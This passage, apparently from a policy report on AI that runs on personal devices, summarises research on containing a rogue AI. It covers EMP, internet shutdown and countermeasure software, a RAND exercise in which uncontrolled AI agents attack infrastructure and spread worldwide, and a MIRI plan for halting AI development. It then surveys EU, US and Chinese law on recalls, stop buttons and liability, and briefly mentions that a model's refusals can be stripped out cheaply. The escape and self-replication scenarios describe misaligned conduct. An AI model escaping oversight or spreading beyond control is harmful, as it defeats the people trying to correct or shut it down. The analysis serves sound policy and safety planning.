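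A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces a pulse that induces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. If the pulse peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, a 1-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, which can destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, so data centres may be well protected. The pulse from one explosion exceeds 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one.

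The pulse would work only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. Vermeer doubts this, because the pulse could wreck power grids while the AI survived on shielded machines or restored itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Long cables pick up more of the pulse, so an unplugged phone would probably be less vulnerable than equipment connected to the grid. But if the grid failed, a phone that ran a model constantly would soon run out of battery.

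An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all these companies, and most are probably based abroad.
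- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers went down, stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical connections.** Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points worldwide, and companies operate or plan over 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private links and connections within countries would remain.

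Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it without using the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to operate. Edge AI makes a shutdown even less effective, because a model that fits on a laptop keeps running without a connection.

The last option is to release software against the AI. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself widely and use up computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find the AI's copies and delete them. This second kind would have to be independent enough to defeat a rogue AI and still remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. It might have an advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI might have to rely on many poorly suited devices.

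Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but still highly speculative. He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and advance planning with other countries more important. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his paper doesn't show that a rogue AI would be unstoppable. Many governments acting together could use those measures in many places at once.

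### RAND's rehearsal of a rogue AI attack

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to such a crisis. In spring 2025, it began a series of four exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

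Players struggled to choose a response before they knew the cause of the attack, because the options conflicted. Many would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and prepared for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would have needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. Acting on a wrong guess in the first week could therefore have ruined the best response for the second week.

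All four groups wanted to shut down the machines that might be infected, but they doubted the government could do it. The government had no list of which machines were most at risk, and it would have needed help from their manufacturers and operators, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into such products, since an attacker who controlled the software could disable a software switch. Others worried that putting switches in so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

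The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the scenario so that the agents spread. It's better evidence of what experienced officials think they lack. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible containment measures before any incident.

### Plans for a general halt

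Governments could also try to stop dangerous AI work before a system escapes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares five plans for doing so. The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI.

One plan is to stop producing new AI chips. Only a few dozen highly advanced factories make them, and rival states could check fairly easily that these had closed. Another is to wait until AI has caused substantial harm, deal with the emergency and then monitor computing power worldwide. Three plans from other people rely respectively on a treaty and licences, limits built into hardware, and threats by states to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects. All five need substantial control over AI chips or data centres.

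Barnett and colleagues graded how ready the technology is for each measure. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, and "low" means that no working prototype exists.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspect data centres | High |
| Limit the release of open models | High |
| Make models that run only on specific hardware | Low |
| Make models that users can't retrain for dangerous tasks | Low |
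| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

The grades are preliminary and cover only the technology. For example, limiting the release of open models needs no new technology, but it would require governments to agree and would take away benefits that many users value.

Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers from monitoring, and would include these machines only if advanced models had already spread widely or dangerous work needed very little computing power. They expect a system confined to data centres to be fairly simple to switch off in an emergency. Finding many copies on personal computers or in a botnet could be "effectively impossible", and they don't know whether anyone could shut such a system down. They suggest making it harder for an AI to spread, for example by requiring cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms to check that their customers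 are real people.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that these plans would give governments far more power over computing, but argue that acting early would be less intrusive because a few data centres are easier to supervise than everyone's devices. If governments waited until dangerous models could fit on a laptop, enforcing a halt could mean monitoring what people run at home.

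## What does the law require of those who put AI on devices?

No government has adopted a general halt on advanced AI, but existing laws put duties on identifiable organisations, such as the developer that releases a model, the company that sells a device, or the employer that uses it. A law can, however, impose a duty on someone who has no means of carrying it out. If a court ordered Google to replace its models, Google could do so for Gemini Nano on connected phones, but not for a copy of Gemma 4 on a stranger's laptop.

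The EU has the most detailed rules. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Act applies to companies that supply AI in the EU even if they have no office there. The text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya exempts people who use AI purely for personal purposes from the duties of professional users. Someone who runs Gemma 4 at home therefore has almost no duties under the Act. The table shows when the main EU duties begin and who can carry them out.

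| Duty in EU law | Applies from | Vendor-managed model | User-run model | Embedded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risk | August 2025 | The model's developer | The developer, mainly before release | The model's developer |
| Provide a way to stop a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 | The vendor | Whoever builds a system around the model | The product's maker |
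| Correct, disable or recall a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 | The vendor, through an update | The system's builder, but only for copies it can reach | The maker, if it can reach the product |
| Supply security updates | December 2027 | The vendor | A business that sells software containing the model | The maker |
| Pay for damage caused by a defect | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | The vendor | A business that sells software containing the model | The maker |
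| Get consent to store software on a device | Already in force | The vendor | Nobody, because the user requests the download | The maker, at least for later additions |

### Assessing a model before release

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They cover any developer that puts such a model on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. The law firm Freshfields explains that putting a model on the market includes uploading it to a public repository or handing over a physical copy.

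The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's text, the law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Engineers estimate this number with a simple formula:

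training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 stands for roughly two operations per weight per token to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A phone can hold a model of about 7 billion weights at most. Training one on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixteenth of the threshold. Training a model with 40 billion weights, which would fill the largest consumer graphics card, on as many tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a third of the threshold. Few models that fit on one consumer device will therefore reach it. But under the Act's recitals, the computing used to generate synthetic training data also counts, which raises the total for a distilled model.

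Most of these models still count as general-purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough criterion of 10²³ FLOP of training compute for models that generate language, which is typical for a model with a billion weights. A narrow model, such as one that only transcribes speech, doesn't qualify however much compute its training took. A smaller version of a general-purpose model also counts, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

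Neither threshold depends on where a model will run. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, but chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. They can also estimate it before release, when they may not know who will download the model. A model that can help with hacking can do so on any computer, but where it runs affects whether anyone can monitor it or repair it later. A downloadable model may therefore need a more thorough assessment before release than a hosted one with the same abilities, and a compute threshold can't distinguish between the two.

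The comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 suggested that the threshold also becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. The Commission can add a model to the systemic-risk category by decision, and Article 51 requires it to adjust the thresholds when technology changes. One criterion for such a decision is the number of registered users, which works for a hosted service but not for a downloaded model that needs no registration.

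Open models get a partial exemption. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires all developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also prepare technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, unless they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The exemption makes some sense because anyone can examine published weights, but the weights don't reveal how the developer trained or tested the model.

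People who alter a model can legally become its provider, but hardly any will. According to Freshfields, the Commission's test is whether the alteration takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the person can't estimate the original compute, the limit for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². *AI Goes Off the Grid* cites researchers who removed nearly all of Llama 2's refusals with 100 training examples and an hour on one consumer graphics card. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ in an hour, so it would have to run for more than ten years to reach the limit. The rule therefore exempts harmless hobbyists, but also people who remove a model's refusals, which is the alteration that worries regulators most.

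### Stopping a system

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The requirement applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or border control, and to AI that performs a safety function in certain products. It does not cover an assistant that summarises its owner's messages.

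Those people normally work for the organisation that uses the system. The article doesn't require the maker to have a remote switch as well, so an isolated machine with a good stop button can comply. If a company builds a tool on Gemma 4 to rank job applicants, that company has to provide the stop function rather than Google, which supplied only the model.

The requirement for a safe state is useful in principle, since a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane wouldn't meet it. However, the AI Act leaves cars largely to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Its requirements also apply to each system individually, so they don't cover a whole fleet stopping at once.

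Article 14 does not apply yet because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, postponed the high-risk rules. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment tool, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also reduces the burden for some safety components in such products, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

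Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Omnibus also clarified a grace period for older systems. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the model might count as such a change, which could give a maker a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one would be safer.

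California came close to imposing a broader duty in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training any model that would take more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Open-source developers feared that they would have to guarantee the shutdown of other people's copies. The final text limited the requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so downloaded copies could have kept running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

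### Taking a system back

*Article 20* of the EU's AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, if the company has reason to think the system breaks the rules. The company must also inform distributors and professional users. Under the Act, recalling a system can mean either taking it back or disabling it. A company can therefore recall software on an internet-connected phone or robot by sending an update that disables it.

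The duty under Article 20 depends on what the vendor knows. A vendor that keeps no record of requests, as Google promises for AICore, may learn of a fault only through complaints. Article 20 applies from the same dates as Article 14.

The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which is already in force. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can examine a model through an API or its source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can then request that the developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission may talk to the developer first, and if the developer promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

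Google could comply with a recall of Gemini Nano by removing the model from connected devices. With Gemma 4, it could only delete its own copies, ask repositories to delete theirs and warn users, which would be a withdrawal at best. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models, so it is unclear how much a developer would have to do about copies it can't reach.

Since the end of July 2026, companies that build on someone else's model have also been able to use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report a model developer that they think has broken its duties. An app maker could complain if a developer gave it too little information to use the model safely.

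### Repairing faults and reporting incidents

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including phones, browsers and smart speakers. Cars and medical devices have their own rules. From 11 December 2027, makers must fix security weaknesses throughout a support period, which must normally last at least five years. They must also tell buyers when that period ends.

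The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. If a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. These rules concern security, so they cover only some of a model's faults. A flaw that lets a malicious web page make a phone's assistant forward private messages could count as a weakness, but wrong advice about medicines normally wouldn't.

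Where suitable, products must install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. Makers must also deliver these updates separately from new features where technically feasible. This could help a Chrome user who wants security fixes but prefers the current version of Gemini Nano. Separation may be hard if the fault is in the model's weights, because the fix is a new set of weights, which may also change the model's behavior in other ways. Google could more easily separate a fix to the filters around the model.

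The Cyber Resilience Act exempts free and open-source software if its developer doesn't make money from it. This exemption probably applies to many models that people download. A business that sells a product containing such a model has to meet the Act's requirements itself, and has to repair or replace the model if its developer stops maintaining it.

American state laws concentrate on much larger models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, replaced the earlier idea of a shutdown requirement with transparency rules. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's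 RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. A developer that has published a model's weights can report only the incidents it hears about, and neither law requires it to monitor what people do with their copies.

### Paying for damage

From 9 December 2026, EU countries have to apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a company's loss of business records. If a faulty assistant deletes someone's family photos, for example, the owner may have a claim.

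Under the old rules, a maker could usually defend itself by showing that the defect didn't exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes this defence for defects that come from software or updates within the maker's control, or from the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe. A maker that can still supply updates has that control. Suppose that Google releases a version of Gemini Nano that misreads dosage instructions, and a phone owner takes too much of a medicine. Google couldn't escape liability by showing that the phone was fine when it was sold. It would have a much stronger defence if it had offered a repair and the owner had refused to install it.

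This ties liability to the power to change a model, which seems fair, but it could also tempt makers to give up that power. A maker that designed a toy robot without an update channel would avoid liability for later updates, though it would still be liable for defects present at the start. The Cyber Resilience Act limits this temptation by requiring security updates for connected products.

The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a model with its refusals removed is therefore unlikely to be liable under it. It is arguable whether Google supplies Gemma 4 as part of a commercial activity, since the model is free but may attract customers to Google's paid services. A company that builds Gemma 4 into a product it sells is liable for the whole product, including the model.

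Claims about local AI may also be hard to prove. Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But a vendor can't disclose prompts it doesn't keep, so the only record may be on the owner's phone. The EU had planned a separate AI liability directive, which might have helped people who have to prove fault. It withdrew the draft in February 2025, as *AI Goes Off the Grid* notes.

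### Asking before installing a model

Hanff's main complaint about Chrome rests on the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the law best known for cookie banners. Its consent rule covers any information, personal or not, that a company stores on a user's device, so it can apply to a file of model weights. The relevant exception covers storage that is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested.

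Someone who clicks a button to summarise a page can reasonably be said to have requested the model that does it, and someone who downloads Gemma 4 has clearly requested the file. This is harder to say of someone who only opened a browser. Even if scam detection counts as part of a safe browser, help with writing probably doesn't, and both use the same file. Makers of embedded products have a stronger case if the model is already installed when the customer buys the product, but a new model installed later again raises the question of whether the customer requested it.

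The Cyber Resilience Act complicates matters by favouring automatic security updates. A small security repair fits the ePrivacy exception better than a multi-gigabyte model with new functions. A vendor could avoid most of the dispute by asking the user's permission once, before the first download, and stating its size. National authorities enforce the ePrivacy Directive and can impose heavy fines, as France's did when it fined Google €150 million over cookies at the start of 2022.

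### Handling data that never leaves the device

A business that runs a model locally must still comply with the GDPR. A clinic that summarises patients' messages with Gemma 4 decides why and how it uses their data. It therefore needs a legal basis, must secure the computer, and must answer patients who ask what it holds about them. It avoids the rules on contracts and data transfers that come with using an outside provider.

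A vendor's position is less certain. If Gemini Nano runs on a phone and Google receives no data, Google may have few direct duties for what the model reads. The GDPR's recitals encourage makers to design products with privacy in mind, but this isn't binding. However, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a company can share responsibility for data without having access to them. A regulator could argue that a vendor is responsible if it decides which messages and calendar entries its assistant combines. If courts accepted this, the GDPR would cover the failures that Chung and Badhe describe.

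A model's weights can also raise data-protection problems. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because people may be able to extract some of that data. A developer could remove someone's details from its next version, but it couldn't delete them from copies that others have downloaded.

### Giving rivals access to the phone

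Apple and Google control the operating systems that local assistants run on. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires them to give other companies free access to the same iOS and Android features that their own services use. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI on Android, where Google's Gemini has close access to the system. The law provides for a binding decision within six months of the opening of proceedings. For iOS, the Commission's decisions of March 2025 mainly concerned connected devices such as headphones and watches. They covered notifications and background operation, which a maker of AI glasses would also need.

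This could give users some of the independence that vendor-managed models don't. Someone who dislikes Gemini Nano's rules could choose another assistant without losing features that only the built-in one can use. The main objection is privacy, because each assistant with deep access to messages and the screen is another way for data to leave the phone. The law lets Apple and Google take precautions that are strictly necessary to protect the system. But they have a commercial interest in calling a precaution necessary, so someone independent has to check whether it is.

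No equivalent duty exists for models that users run on a PC, where people can already install what they like. The duty also doesn't cover most embedded products, because it applies only to a few very large platforms.

### Registering and labelling

China regulates AI mainly as a service to the public. Under its rules of 2022 and 2023, services that could influence public opinion must undergo security assessments and register with a government agency. Providers must also prevent illegal content and promote "socialist core values", according to *AI Goes Off the Grid*. These duties make little distinction between open and closed models. A company that offers a generative assistant on phones in China therefore can't avoid them by running the model locally. The rules are much harder to enforce against a person who runs a foreign model on their own.

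Both China and the EU require labels on AI-generated content. In China, more detailed rules have applied since September 2025, and app stores must check that apps comply. The EU's requirement for machine-readable marks has applied to new systems since August 2026 and to certain older ones since 2 December. Vendors and makers can build the marks into their software. Open-source systems are not exempt from the EU requirement, but people who run a model themselves are still able to leave the marks out.

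### Proposals for models that nobody supervises

The duties above work best when a business still controls the model. *AI Goes Off the Grid* proposes ways to make user-run models safer without that control, most of which rely on cooperation.

The article proposes, for example, that open-source communities and professions set their own standards for showing where content came from. Journalists might agree on how to mark an authentic photograph, and contributors who ignored the rules would damage their reputation. It rejects compulsory tracing because that would destroy much of the privacy that local AI offers. The weakness of a voluntary system is that fraudsters have no reason to take part. Voluntary marks can help an honest photographer prove that a picture is genuine, but until nearly everyone uses them, a missing mark is little evidence that a picture is fake.

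Another idea is an "ethical runtime environment", an optional layer of software that checks a model's integrity and enforces limits the user chooses. Parents could restrict what an assistant tells their children, and a researcher could log risky experiments. If the model crossed a limit, the software would pause it until the user gave permission. *AI Goes Off the Grid* warns that protected hardware is often too slow for this, although the results for TZ-LLM suggest that the slowdown is shrinking. Such software could protect people from a tampered model or their own mistakes, but it would not stop users who want to cause harm, since they can switch it off.

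Public repositories can help people spot dangerous projects early, because they show the code, training data and discussions behind many open models. Researchers have built a program that searches such records for ethical violations. But such monitoring can't detect changes that people make at home and never publish.

*AI Goes Off the Grid* bases its approach to governance on the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. Regulators, standards bodies, repositories and professional groups would each set rules in their own area and copy what works elsewhere. This suits a technology that crosses borders, and groups such as doctors may know their own risks better than a national regulator does. The article acknowledges that people could choose the body with the weakest rules. Someone who downloads a model on their own may not belong to any of these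 groups.

Some developers try to control how their models are used through licences that forbid, for example, disinformation. According to the article, these licences are probably unenforceable, because copyright may not protect model weights and the developer would have to find out who broke the terms.

The last proposal is a liability safe harbour, which would protect developers and users from claims if they had taken reasonable precautions. To qualify, developers might have to test for known ways of getting around a model's refusals and document foreseeable risks. The article argues that without this protection, fear of lawsuits drives responsible developers away from open discussion. Ohio already has a comparable law that gives companies with good security a legal defence after a data breach. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have linked protection for AI developers to certification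 by approved private bodies.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that an injured person might get nothing if the developer followed the rules and nobody can find the user. The companies that set the standard could also make it too easy to meet. In the EU, a safe harbour would conflict with the new Product Liability Directive, under which a maker can be liable even if it was careful. A safe harbour might suit small open-source projects better than large vendors, which can buy insurance and spread the cost of claims over many customers.

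Others would regulate the chips instead, as several plans for a general halt do. But to control finished models on ordinary laptops, governments would have to restrict machines owned by billions of people, most of whom do nothing dangerous with them.

Rules about uses avoid that problem because they apply wherever the model runs. Fraud is a crime whether the criminal used a hosted model, a local one or no model. The EU has also banned AI systems for making non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, with no exemption for open-source software. But punishment comes after the harm, and the police must first identify the offender, who leaves no log with a provider when the model runs locally. That may be acceptable for most fraud, as it was before AI, but it is much less acceptable for a biological attack, where deterrence may fail and the damage can't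 be undone. The last good opportunity to intervene against such harms is before the developer publishes the weights. Yet most models small enough for a phone or laptop fall below the thresholds that would require a thorough assessment then.
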